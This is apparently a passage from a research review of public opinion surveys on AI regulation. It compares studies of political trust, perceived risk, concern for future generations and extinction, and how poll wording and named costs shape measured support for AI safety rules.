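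The answers of well-off respondents are another sign that the question does not measure support for strict rules. High income and education were associated with stronger agreement that AI requires regulation. Yet in the conjoint experiment, people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job leaned 8.5 points less towards rules that put safety first than people with none of these.

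Finally, Lundgren and Tallberg published a single estimate of trust's effect across seven countries whose governments take different positions on AI rules. They describe the US government as emphasising innovation and leaving much to the market, and Americans who trust it might follow its lead, as Poles who trusted their government seem to have done on climate policy. If trust raises support for strict rules where the government favours them and lowers it where the government opposes them, the average effect could be close to zero even though trust matters in every country. Separate regressions for the seven countries would show whether this is happening.

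### American views on slowing AI down or banning it

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) examined support for more drastic policies, using a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 American adults that supplemented the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) series. Three questions measured support for slowing AI development through regulation or public campaigns. Three more measured support for banning AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and sentient AI. A slowdown or a ban plainly means giving something up, though none of the questions specified what or how much. Average support was 4.8 out of 7 for slowing down and 4.7 for bans.

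The survey asked separately about trust in governments, in the companies that build AI and in the technology itself. The table shows how each kind of trust was related to support for slowing AI down. The first column gives simple correlations, and the others give standardised coefficients.

| | On its own | With the other kinds of trust held fixed | With perceived risk also held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
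| Trust in governments, one question | −0.28 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Trust in governments, three questions | −0.05 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.41 | −0.27 | −0.14 |
| Trust in the technology | −0.46 | −0.37 | −0.18 |
| Perceived risk | 0.60 | not included | 0.49 |

People who trust governments more are either less supportive of a slowdown or no different from others, depending on the measure. But among people with the same levels of trust in AI companies and in AI, those who trust governments more are more supportive. The relationship changes because people who trust governments also tend to trust AI companies (the correlation is 0.68 for the single question) and AI, and trust in the companies and the technology makes a slowdown seem unnecessary.

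The illustrative model predicted this kind of cancellation. In the American data, the three-question measure of trust in governments is almost uncorrelated with support for a slowdown or for bans (−0.01), but it predicts both when the regression includes the other kinds of trust. Pollsters who asked only about trust in government could easily have missed the relationship.

One measure of trust in governments is a single question about how far people trust governments as a part of AI systems. The other measure adds two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which is closer to perceived effectiveness than to trust. The single question predicts support much less well than the three together, so much of the stronger result probably reflects belief in governments' power to regulate. Part of the gap may also arise because one question measures an attitude less reliably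 than three.

Perceived risk was the best predictor of support. Adding it to the regression raised the share of variation explained from 28% to 46% for slowing down and from 20% to 46% for bans. Trust in companies then no longer predicted opposition to bans, as one would expect if people who trust the companies oppose bans because they see less danger.

The coefficients for risk are probably somewhat too high. All four risk questions asked whether people agreed that AI is harmful, and all three ban questions asked whether they agreed with a ban. Some people tend to agree with any survey statement, and they would score high on both. For one of the slowdown questions, agreeing meant opposing a slowdown, which may be one reason risk predicted support for bans (0.59) more strongly than support for a slowdown (0.49). One of the risk questions asked about harm to future generations, but a person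 can expect such harm without caring much about it.

People who distrust the government might prefer a ban to a licence. If so, trust in governments should matter less for bans than for gentler measures. In these data it mattered slightly less (0.20 against 0.23), but the difference could easily be chance. None of the policies was a licence, so the idea still needs a proper test.

### Where the American and seven-country results conflict

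The two surveys' results on trust in government conflict less than the labels "significant" and "not significant" suggest. With risk held fixed, Bullock and colleagues' single question has a coefficient of 0.08 (confidence interval roughly 0.01 to 0.15). The rough conversion of the seven-country result gave 0.04, with an interval that reached 0.09. Both results are compatible with a small positive effect. The larger coefficient of 0.16 from the three-question measure is not, but the seven-country survey had no question about the government's power to regulate AI.

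The findings on trust in companies do conflict. Americans who trusted AI companies were less supportive of slowing AI down, whereas people in the seven countries who trusted technology companies were, if anything, slightly more likely to say that AI requires regulation. The companies differ, since "technology companies" includes phone makers and online shops as well as AI labs, but the policies differ more. A trusted company can operate under some kind of regulation, and many people may think that good companies welcome it, but a slowdown or a ban would stop the company from doing what people trust it to do.

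Bullock and colleagues could explain 46% of the variation in answers about a slowdown, while Lundgren and Tallberg could explain only 15% of the variation in responses to the statement that AI requires regulation. A wider spread of answers doesn't account for this gap, since the standard deviation was slightly lower for the slowdown (1.56) than for the general statement (1.63). Disagreement about a specific restriction seems to be much more closely connected to people's trust and fears than disagreement about regulation in general.

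Neither survey can show what causes what, because people who want AI slowed down may come to believe that governments can do it.

### A German survey without a question about trust

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) uses a telephone survey of 1,506 people that the German government commissioned in June 2023. About 90% thought there should be legal requirements for AI. Because so few people were opposed, the objection that there is little variation to explain is stronger here than for the seven-country survey.

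Cremaschi and colleagues used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows point from each variable to the variables it directly predicts. A computer searches for the set of arrows that best fits the data without being too complicated. Each variable then has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. The method can separate direct links from indirect ones. For example, fear of AI might predict support for regulation only because fearful people find the existing rules too weak. The arrows do not prove causation. Cremaschi and colleagues also ruled out some arrows in advance, such as any from opinions about AI to voting intention.

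The best predictor of support for legal requirements was a person's view of the European Union's planned AI rules, which accounted for 33% of the variation. Support was 93% among people who thought the rules were not strict enough and 73% among those who thought them too strict. However, the two questions measure nearly the same opinion, and only 23% of respondents had heard of the EU rules. Voting intention accounted for another 13% of the variation, and having recently seen something about AI in the media for 12%.

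Support was slightly higher among people who feared that AI will become uncontrollable, just as it was higher among people who perceived more risk in the other surveys. But this fear was linked to support only through people's views of the EU rules. The network's probabilities imply that support was about 91% among people who strongly shared the fear and 88% among those who strongly rejected it.

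The result for politics conflicts with the seven-country survey. Support for legal requirements was 94% among Germans who intended to vote for the left, 88% among those who intended to vote for the right and 84% among the rest, including non-voters. Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology with three questions about equality, public ownership and welfare, and these may miss party loyalty. In the American survey, conservatives supported bans slightly more than liberals did, so the political right is not less supportive of AI rules everywhere.

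The German survey had no question about trust, so the link between voting intention and support may partly reflect trust. Nonvoters often distrust politicians, and they were the least supportive group. An effect of trust would fit the heuristic theory, but a survey would have to measure trust to show it.

### Trust in governments to regulate AI

In the first half of 2025, the Pew Research Center directly asked adults in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*). In the median country, 55% did and 32% did not. Trust ranged from 22% in Greece to 89% in India, and it was around two-thirds or higher in Germany, the Netherlands, Australia, South Africa, Indonesia and Israel.

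The polling firm Ipsos found almost the same average in a 30-country survey in March and April 2025. *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that 54% trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, while 48% trusted companies that use AI to keep their data safe. These figures do not show that people trust governments more than labs, because protecting customers' data is a different task from keeping advanced AI under control. In most of the seven countries that Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed, general confidence was higher in technology companies than in the government.

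The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives the Ipsos figures by country. Trust was highest in Singapore, at 81%, and lowest in the United States, at 31%.

Pew's figure for the United States is considerably higher than Ipsos's. In Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. The wording probably explains much of the gap, since Ipsos asked about the government rather than the country, and about regulating AI responsibly rather than effectively. Some Americans who like their country dislike whoever is running it, and it is easier to believe that a powerful state could regulate AI effectively than that it would do so responsibly.

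Trust also depends on which party is in power. In most of the 25 countries, supporters of the governing party trusted their country to regulate AI more than other people did. In the United States, which had a Republican president at the time, 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners trusted the country to do this, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. The AIMS survey took place two years earlier, under a Democratic president, so the Americans who trusted the government then were probably different people.

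In 19 countries, people who were more excited than concerned about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it, with a gap of 35 percentage points in Greece. Lundgren and Tallberg likewise found that people who saw AI as a risk had less confidence in their government. This is a problem for advocates of strict rules, because their most natural supporters, the people most worried about AI, have the least faith in the institutions that would enforce those rules.

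### Why country averages cannot explain individual opinions

Americans have little trust in their government on AI but want more regulation. In a survey reported by Stanford HAI, 41% of Americans said that federal AI regulation will not go far enough and 27% said that it will go too far. Worry about too little regulation was more common in all fifty states. India, by contrast, had the highest trust in Pew's survey and the lowest agreement in the seven-country survey that AI requires regulation. These results suggest but do not establish that distrust makes people want rules.

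The conclusion does not follow. Imagine two countries in which trusting people are 20 points more likely than distrustful people to support an AI rule:

- In the first country, 80% of people trust the government. The rule has the support of 70% of trusting people and 50% of the others, which makes 66% overall.
- In the second country, only 30% trust the government. The rule has the support of 90% of trusting people and 70% of the others, which makes 76% overall.

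The less trusting country is more supportive, even though people who trust more also support more within each country, because something else, such as greater fear of AI, raises everyone's support there. Real countries differ in many such ways at once, including wealth, the size of the AI industry and how people use survey scales. In the seven-country experiment, for example, Chinese respondents rated every kind of proposal higher than respondents in any other country did.

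Opinions about regulation can also influence trust. A person who thinks the government is doing too little about AI has good reason to say they do not trust it to regulate AI responsibly, so some of the 31% figure may reflect demand for stricter rules. General questions about whether politicians are honest and competent avoid most of this problem and are therefore better for explaining support than questions about trust on AI.

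Only data on individuals can show whether the Americans who are distrustful are the same people who support regulation. In the AIMS survey, they often were. Americans who trusted governments less were more supportive of slowing AI down because they also distrusted the companies and the technology. This fits Aghion and colleagues' argument that distrust of business leads people to demand regulation. It also fits the heuristic theory, since trust in governments raised support among people with the same level of distrust in the companies.

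### Whom Americans trust

How Americans rank possible AI regulators depends on the role a survey asks about. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) reports parallel surveys in the United States and China about trust in the bodies involved in governing AI. In both countries, people trusted their own government most and the rival government least, with the European Union, technology firms and research institutes in between. Pew also found that few Americans (13%) trusted China to regulate AI effectively, but in its survey they trusted the European Union (43%) about as much as their own country (44%).

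Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) gives a different ranking. The polling company asked Americans whom they trust to use AI responsibly and subtracted the share who distrust each group from the share who trust it. AI companies scored −14, better than large technology companies (−18), news organisations (−22) and the federal government. Only the respondents themselves (+16), their families (+7) and their friends (+5) had positive scores.

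These rankings are compatible if people separate using AI from governing it. Someone may fear that the federal government would use AI for surveillance and still think writing the rules is its job. Both rankings are also relative, so the government can come first in Li's list even if most people have little trust in anyone on it, as the low figures from Ipsos suggest.

The petrol tax experiment by Jacobs and Matthews suggests that the choice of regulator could matter a lot for a costly AI rule. The seven-country experiment gives less reason to expect this. Americans chose proposals from government authorities only 2.8 points more often than proposals from technology firms, whereas they favored safety over innovation by 16.8 points. But the experiment varied who would develop the rules and left out who would enforce them, and respondents who distrust both the government and the companies have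 no reason to prefer either. In a better test, respondents would be offered other regulators, such as a panel of independent scientists or an agency with a good safety record, and would be told which of them has the power to stop a company.

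## Future generations and human extinction in opinion about AI

The values explanation is largely untested on AI. No known study measures concern for future generations, political trust and support for AI rules in the same people. No survey seems to link concern for future generations to support for AI rules, even without measuring trust. Psychologists have measured both this concern and worry about AI, but neither trust nor support for AI rules.

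The indirect evidence is mixed. Most people say they have a duty to future generations, but in 2023 the people who felt this most strongly were hardly more worried about AI than anyone else.

### Longtermism and worry about AI

Longtermism is the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority. *The Longtermism Beliefs Scale* (Syropoulos, Law and colleagues, 2023) develops seven statements to measure how far ordinary Americans agree with it. In the final version, respondents rate each statement from 0 to 100 four times, thinking in turn of people who will live 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million years from now.

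Agreement usually falls as the people get further away in time. The published version of the research (Syropoulos, Law and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 20% of participants scored high at every distance, and Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) put the share at roughly 25% of the US population. In the study that introduced this measure, a score was "high" if it was above the sample's average for 1,000 years. The share therefore shows how many people's concern doesn't fade with distance, rather than how many meet a fixed moral standard.

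In one survey of 1,098 people, longtermist beliefs correlated at 0.48 or more with support for ten policies, based on laws in several countries, that protect future generations. That link is much stronger than the one the climate meta-analysis found for altruistic and environmental values, but it is partly circular. The seven statements used to measure longtermist beliefs include that reducing extinction risks is important and that we should always keep future generations in view, and anyone who agrees with these two has nearly endorsed the policies.

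The same researchers asked about AI in three of their studies, with much weaker results.

| Respondents | Question | Correlation for AI | Correlation for climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 397 | How concerned are you about this threat? | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 402 | How does it rank among six threats that concern you? | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| 903 | How concerned are you about this threat? | No clear link | 0.41 to 0.50 |

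The negative correlation probably results partly from the ranking. If longtermists move climate change up the list, another threat has to move down, even if they worry about it as much as other people do. Still, the two studies without a ranking found at most a slight link. The link to climate change is more reliable. Law, Syropoulos and Young (2023), in *Why Do Longtermists Care about Protecting the Environment*, also found more support for climate policy among longtermists.

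These answers date from 2023 or earlier. By then people had heard for decades that climate change threatens their descendants, but few had heard the same about AI. The correlation could be much higher now. If it isn't, concern for future generations can't be raising support for AI rules much by making people worry about AI. It could still raise support directly, because two people who see the same danger may differ in how much they mind the loss of future lives.

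### Felt responsibility to future generations

A sense of duty to future people is much more common than longtermism. *Responsibility to future generations* (Syropoulos, Law and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed 2009–2011 surveys of 109,513 people in 34 European countries. In every country except Latvia, where the figure was 48%, most respondents agreed that reforms to benefit future generations are needed even if they mean some sacrifices now. Their answers were almost unrelated to whether they were on the left or the right.

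The statement mentions sacrifices but not how large they are or who would carry out the reforms, so respondents had little reason to think about trust.

American samples provide better evidence of the link to policy. Among 1,800 people, felt responsibility to future generations predicted support for conservation policies with a standardised coefficient of 0.47, or 0.35 after controlling for ideology, education, income, age and religiosity. The regression did not include trust. Conservatives felt somewhat less responsible to future generations than liberals did, but this gap was about half the size of the gap in felt responsibility to reduce climate change. An appeal to future generations might therefore divide the parties less than an appeal to a cause already associated with one of them.

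Syropoulos and colleagues also tried to increase felt responsibility in an experiment with 3,175 Americans. A control group wrote about their daily routine, and each of the other groups did one of five tasks.

| Task | Change in felt responsibility (standard deviations) | Change in support for environmental policies |
|---|---|---|
| Write to someone who will be 28 in 2050 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Write about sacrifices that past generations made | 0.22 | 0.02 |
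| Write about one's own legacy | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Watch a video about preserving the Grand Canyon | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Read an extract from a book on longtermism | 0.14 | 0.14 |

All five tasks increased participants' sense of responsibility, but only the letter and the book extract significantly raised support for policies. The extract did not mention climate change, so it can't have worked by telling people how bad climate change will be. The legacy exercise had raised donations in earlier studies but had no significant effect on them here.

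After writing about past sacrifices, people felt more responsible but were no more supportive of policies. This is at most weak evidence against the values explanation, because the estimates are imprecise. If responsibility affects support as strongly as the experiment's correlations imply, the task should have raised support by about 0.1 points on the six-point scale, which is within the confidence interval (−0.10 to 0.15).

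### Whether extinction is uniquely bad

The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed a thought experiment that separates concern for the living from concern for the future. It compares three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone, and one that kills everyone. Survivors of the second outcome could rebuild, but the third would end the human future. Parfit thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was a greater loss than the difference between the first and second, but he expected most people to disagree.

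In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested whether people find extinction uniquely bad. Participants first ranked three outcomes, which were no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the loss was greater between no deaths and 80% or between 80% and 100%. Schubert and colleagues counted people who chose the second answer as finding extinction uniquely bad.

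Different groups read different versions, one with zebras in place of humans and another with sterility in place of death. A third version included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences and an explanation that humanity could recover from anything short of extinction. In a fourth, survivors' descendants would eventually live in a world without war, crime or depression. The table shows the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad.

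| Version | British public (1,251) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues replicated their main pattern in American and student samples, except that the sterility version did not differ significantly from the plain one in the American sample. They also surveyed 71 people who considered reducing the risk of extinction their most important cause. Of those who read the plain version and ranked the outcomes as expected, 86% found extinction uniquely bad.

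Some participants may have taken the reminder as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. The zebra version, which contains no such hint, also raised the share in both countries. This supports Schubert and colleagues' explanation that people focus on the immediate deaths and forget the future unless something draws their attention to it.

Forgetting about the future is different from not caring about it, and only people who care a great deal about it would find extinction uniquely bad on this test. In a world of 8 billion people, the first catastrophe kills 6.4 billion and the second kills everyone, which is 1.6 billion more. A person who counts deaths would find extinction uniquely bad only if they thought losing the future was worse than another 4.8 billion deaths. Someone who thought it was as bad as 4 billion deaths would care enormously about future people but still not find extinction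 uniquely bad.

An AI catastrophe that killed 80% of humanity would be reason enough for a permit system, whatever happened afterwards. The weight people put on the future decides whether they support an AI rule only when they think the danger to living people is small, or when the rule is very expensive.

### Where extinction ranks among other problems

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, repeated the simpler question of whether extinction would be bad, but not Parfit's comparison. Between 66% and 70% of their American and Chinese participants said it would, compared with 78% of Americans in a small survey by Schubert and colleagues. One of the reasons participants in the 2026 study endorsed most strongly was that extinction would mean failing in our duty to protect future generations.

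When Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans about human extinction on its own, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. Another 251 Americans ranked it against seven other problems, and on average it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

Respondents disagreed about extinction more than its average rank suggests. The standard deviation of its rank was 2.73, by far the largest on the list. If people had picked ranks from 1 to 8 at random, it would have been about 2.3, so many respondents must have put extinction near the top and many others near the bottom. A minority who feel strongly could matter politically, but a poll that asked only about extinction would make them look like a majority.

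The median American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5% but said it would have to be 30% to become the top priority. The Chinese medians were 15% and 40%. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first said how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be to deserve top priority. Thinking about the smaller disaster lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but people's actual priorities hardly changed. A lesson in multiplying the probability of a disaster by its size did not change them either.

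Coleman and colleagues suggest that these priorities are relatively fixed. However, on the same scale from −3 to 3, the control group in one experiment leaned towards preventing extinction (0.54) and the control group in the other towards present problems (−0.68). People's priorities may be hard to change by argument but still depend on the rest of the survey.

### Jobs, children and extinction as messages

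Campaigners have drawn a practical conclusion from the low priority of extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find ones that would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Each respondent saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

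Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk had the lowest average score and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

As in a forced choice between climate policies, a message can come last even if it persuades people. The test also measured motivation to act rather than support for a rule, and each theme's score depends on only three sentences. One unpopular sentence about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public on AI, so they had more reason to look for effective messages than to find out whether people would pay for the resulting policy.

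The success of the messages about children does not show that people care about future generations, because people had today's children in mind. In focus groups, participants repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose deaths the press linked to chatbots. A voter could support a law that makes chatbots safer for teenagers without caring about anyone born in 2100, since the law could show results within a year.

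People without children ranked the theme second, so family interest can't fully explain its appeal. Many respondents must have been thinking of other people's children. The strong response among people over 65 is harder to interpret, because they may have been thinking of their own grandchildren. Syropoulos and colleagues argue that responsibility to future generations appeals across party lines partly because those generations include people's own descendants. A survey could separate these motives by describing the beneficiaries as "your grandchildren", "children alive today" or "people born after 2100". If support were much lower for the last description, responses about "children" would be a poor measure of concern for future generations.

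Some critics worry that warnings about extinction distract people from AI's present harms, such as biased systems. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three preregistered experiments, in which 10,800 people read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential risk. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes says that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems. Campaigners can therefore talk about extinction without undermining other causes, but the warnings may not move many people to act.

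### Fear without concern for the unborn

Extinction may be a weak campaign message, but many people worry about it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. This does not necessarily show concern for humanity's future, because anyone who expects AI to threaten human survival within their lifetime has a reason to worry about themselves and their family, even if they give no weight to future generations.

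Syropoulos and colleagues write that the threat from AI is likely to be most severe for future generations. The public may disagree, because many people think that extinction could come this century and kill people alive now. Perceived risk predicts support for AI rules in both the American and the seven-country surveys, but neither result shows whose lives respondents wanted to protect.

The illustrative model can separate fear of AI from concern for future people by giving living people a weight of 1 and future people a weight of w. Suppose confidence in the government (p) and trust in labs (q) are both 0.5, and an AI permit costs each person 100. One person is frightened of AI but cares little about future people. A second person sees less danger but cares about future people almost as much as living ones.

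| Person | Expected harm (H) | Weight on future people (w) | Benefit of the permit if the harm would fall on living people | Benefit if it would fall on people born after 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frightened | 800 | 0.1 | 200 | 20 |
| Concerned for the future | 500 | 0.9 | 125 | 112.5 |

Both people support a permit that protects people alive today, but only the second would pay to protect people born after 2100. A poll about a near-term danger wouldn't show this difference.

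To show that values drive support, a study would first have to find that, among people who perceive the same risk and have the same trust in government and labs, those more concerned about future generations are more supportive of a costly AI rule. Controlling for perceived risk could hide some of the influence of values if caring about the future makes people notice the danger. The weak link between longtermism and worry about AI suggests that this problem is smaller for AI than for climate change.

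That result alone would not be enough, because kind or agreeable people might express more concern and also support more rules in general. A more convincing test would randomly vary when the harm occurs while keeping its size, its probability and the cost of the rule the same. If values drive support, moving the harm beyond 2100 should reduce support much less among people with high concern than among those with low concern. If fear for oneself and one's family drives support, it should fall sharply in both groups.

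Another test could use Schubert and colleagues' reminder about the long term. If the reminder raised support for a costly AI rule without raising people's estimates of the danger, the most likely explanation would be that it made them pay more attention to future people. If so, it should have little effect on support for a rule whose benefits all arrive within ten years.

Researchers would also have to measure political trust. As in the pension experiment by Jacobs and Matthews, distrustful people might oppose a rule with a distant benefit because they doubt that any government will enforce it long enough, even if they care a lot about people born after 2100.

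## Support for AI rules when a cost is named, and the evidence of votes

Most polls about AI rules leave out what the rules would cost. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% of US adults support independent review of the most powerful AI systems before release, but the question did not include a cost. The seven-country experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg did not include one either.

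When pollsters name a cost, Americans who choose the rule still usually outnumber those who reject it, though often by smaller margins. But that cost nearly always falls on the country or on AI companies. When people voted on carbon taxes, they faced a cost to themselves, and support that had looked solid in polls disappeared.

### Polls that name a cost

Some of the groups behind these polls have a stake in the results. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) presents a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters. Time describes the institute as a nonprofit that advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development, so large majorities for safety rules help its cause. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a poll that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of its rivals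 in technology and so had more reason to hope for low support.

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a survey by Change Research, a polling firm that works mostly for Democratic and progressive clients. In April 2026, a majority of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed supported stricter AI rules even if the country might lose its lead to China. A year earlier, a majority had also wanted to keep that lead, which means many of these voters were giving up something they valued.

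The media polls are meant more to inform readers than to promote a cause. They include Politico's *Poll* (2026), the Fox News poll that Balara (2025) describes in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, and Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026), which the pollster Scott Rasmussen conducted. The table shows how each pollster or its report described the cost. The AI Policy Institute's wording comes from its *AI Crosstabs* (2026).

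| Poll | Cost of choosing the rule | For the rule | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | "developing AI capabilities more slowly" | 80% | 9% |
| Balara | Forgoing "rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China" | About 80% | About 20% |
| AI Policy Institute, mandatory safety tests | "slow innovation and give the government too much control" | 71% | 13% |
| AI Policy Institute, shared international standards | "slow down progress while adversaries like China continue" | 55% | 26% |
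| Politico, Trump voters outside the MAGA movement | "even if that means China develops faster" | 54% | Not reported |
| Politico, MAGA Trump voters | The same | 42% | 42% |
| Napolitan News Service | "might allow countries like China to become the world leader" | 43% | 33% |

Support is nearly twice as high in the Gallup poll as in the Napolitan poll, and the wording probably explains much of the gap. Gallup asked whether the government should "maintain" rules for AI safety and data security. "Maintain" makes safety sound like the status quo, and data security is a benefit that almost everybody wants. The Napolitan poll asked whether limited or "strict" regulation was the bigger risk. It named a specific loss from strict regulation but left respondents to think of the dangers of limited regulation themselves, and 23% were not sure which risk was bigger.

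A better way to measure the effect of a cost is to ask the same people before and after they hear about it. America's New Majority Project, a Republican polling project, did this in 2024. After respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, the share who wanted AI developed as quickly as possible rose by 14 percentage points to 33%, while half still preferred limits. Some respondents may have changed their answers because being asked twice led them to guess that the pollster expected it.

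*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, gave 1,202 respondents arguments for and against regulation. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against it convincing, including that excessive caution would hurt innovation. Yet 79% then supported requiring AI programs that make important decisions about people to pass a government test before use. Experts from both sides had checked the arguments, so this is better evidence than an advocacy group's poll that people can accept that a rule has a cost and still want it. However, the test would cover bias and security flaws, and respondents did not learn what it would cost them.

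### How wording inflates support

In the AI Policy Institute's headline result, voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. The institute writes that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the published wording of this question named bioweapons and AI "evading human control" as dangers the standards would address and gave no drawback.

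The alternative offered affects measured support as much as leaving out the cost does. When the only other option was no regulation, 63% chose a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, compared with 21% when the other option was mandatory standards. Most of the apparent support for a ban came from people who wanted some kind of rule and had no milder one to choose.

A poll question can also give opponents of regulation almost no way to express their view. ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, asked Republican voters how the government should approach risky AI systems. Half chose a review like the one for new medicines, and 41% chose compulsory government approval before release. The only other answer was "Neither", which got 9%, so respondents who preferred voluntary testing could not say so.

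Agree/disagree questions also inflate support, because some people agree with any statement. Suppose 70 of every 100 voters favour a rule, 15 oppose it and 15 have no opinion, but 12 of those with no opinion agree with whatever statement they are given. A statement in favour of the rule would then get 82% agreement, and a statement against it would get 27%, although only 15% oppose the rule. Researchers can detect this problem by giving a random half of the sample the opposite statement.

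This is one reason to be cautious about the institute's highest figures, which all come from agree/disagree questions. For example, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 82% that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. The problem remains when an agree/disagree question mentions a cost. In a British poll of 1,928 adults, Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* found that 89% agreed AI products should wait until they are proved safe, "even if this slows things down".

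The answer options also affect measured support. Verasight's supporters and opponents add up to 100%, so nobody counted as undecided. The AI Policy Institute let people answer "not sure", and 65% supported a formal safety review, with 19% opposed, after reading that it could create red tape and slow innovation. Leaving out the undecided raises support to 77% (65 / 84). Half of the gap between Verasight's 89% and the AI Policy Institute's 65% therefore comes from how undecided people were counted, not from the cost.

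Naming a cost to the nation may make little difference on its own. When the same survey asked voters to choose between compulsory and voluntary review without mentioning red tape or slower innovation, again 65% chose compulsory review. The comparison is not a proper experiment, because the same people answered both questions and the alternatives differed.

### Whose cost it is

Respondents may not see red tape and slower innovation as drawbacks. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 56% of voters were more concerned than excited about the growth of AI. A person who fears AI may regard a slower pace as a benefit, in which case the phrase "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly" describes no sacrifice. Losing the lead over China is a more convincing sacrifice, since 79% of Gallup's respondents said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.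 But that loss would be national, and most people would not notice it in their household budget.

The same cost can be described as national or personal. American GDP is about $85,000 per person, so a rule that lowered GDP by 1% would cost the average person about $850 a year. The German climate experiment compared higher prices with a percentage of GDP and found that the description matters. Distrustful people reacted most strongly when Fairbrother and colleagues named the cost of climate policies, so polls on AI rules that mention only innovation or China may miss the opposition that the trust explanation predicts.

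The polls provide little evidence about trust. In Gallup's survey, 30% of those who favoured keeping safety rules trusted AI to make fair decisions, compared with 56% of those who favoured speed. This matches the earlier American finding that people who trust AI see less need to restrain it.

A person's party is a rough indicator of whether they trust the current government. The AI Policy Institute found that 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported the safety testing that the Trump administration was already doing with AI companies, while 72% of each party supported a bill in Congress to make testing compulsory. Democrats' distrust of the administration could explain the gap in support for the administration's testing, but the gap may also be chance, because 61% of Trump voters and 60% of Harris voters supported that testing when the institute divided the sample by 2024 vote.

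No known experiment has randomly varied the price of an AI safety rule. The closest is a 2019 conjoint experiment with 932 people in Germany, the United Kingdom, India, Chile and China, reported in *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (Ehret, 2022). Respondents compared pairs of algorithms and chose which one to prohibit. The algorithms differed in whether they would create jobs, whether they put people like the respondent at risk of unemployment, and how they handled privacy, discrimination and explanation, among other things.

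People were less likely to prohibit an algorithm if it created jobs, by 13 to 14 percentage points in Germany, the UK and China, 9 in Chile and 7 in India, where the result was less certain. Prohibiting it meant giving up jobs that would have gone to society in general, so people do take some account of losses to others.

Respondents did not put jobs above everything else. Germans were 22 percentage points more likely to prohibit an algorithm if it collected data without consent. They were also more likely than average to prohibit an algorithm with the worst features on privacy, discrimination and transparency, even if it created jobs and threatened none.

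Ehret's respondents also rated each algorithm separately, and the ratings showed much the same pattern as the forced choices. The bigger limitation is that the experiment varied the jobs a technology would bring but included no charge for regulating it. A person who would give up some future jobs to stop a biased algorithm might still refuse to pay a higher bill to have it inspected.

### What a one per cent risk is worth

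One benchmark for how large a price could be reasonable is the value that American government agencies put on preventing a death, about $10 million. The economist Charles Jones starts from this value in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). The figure reflects what people will pay to reduce small risks. If each of 1,000 people would pay $10,000 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

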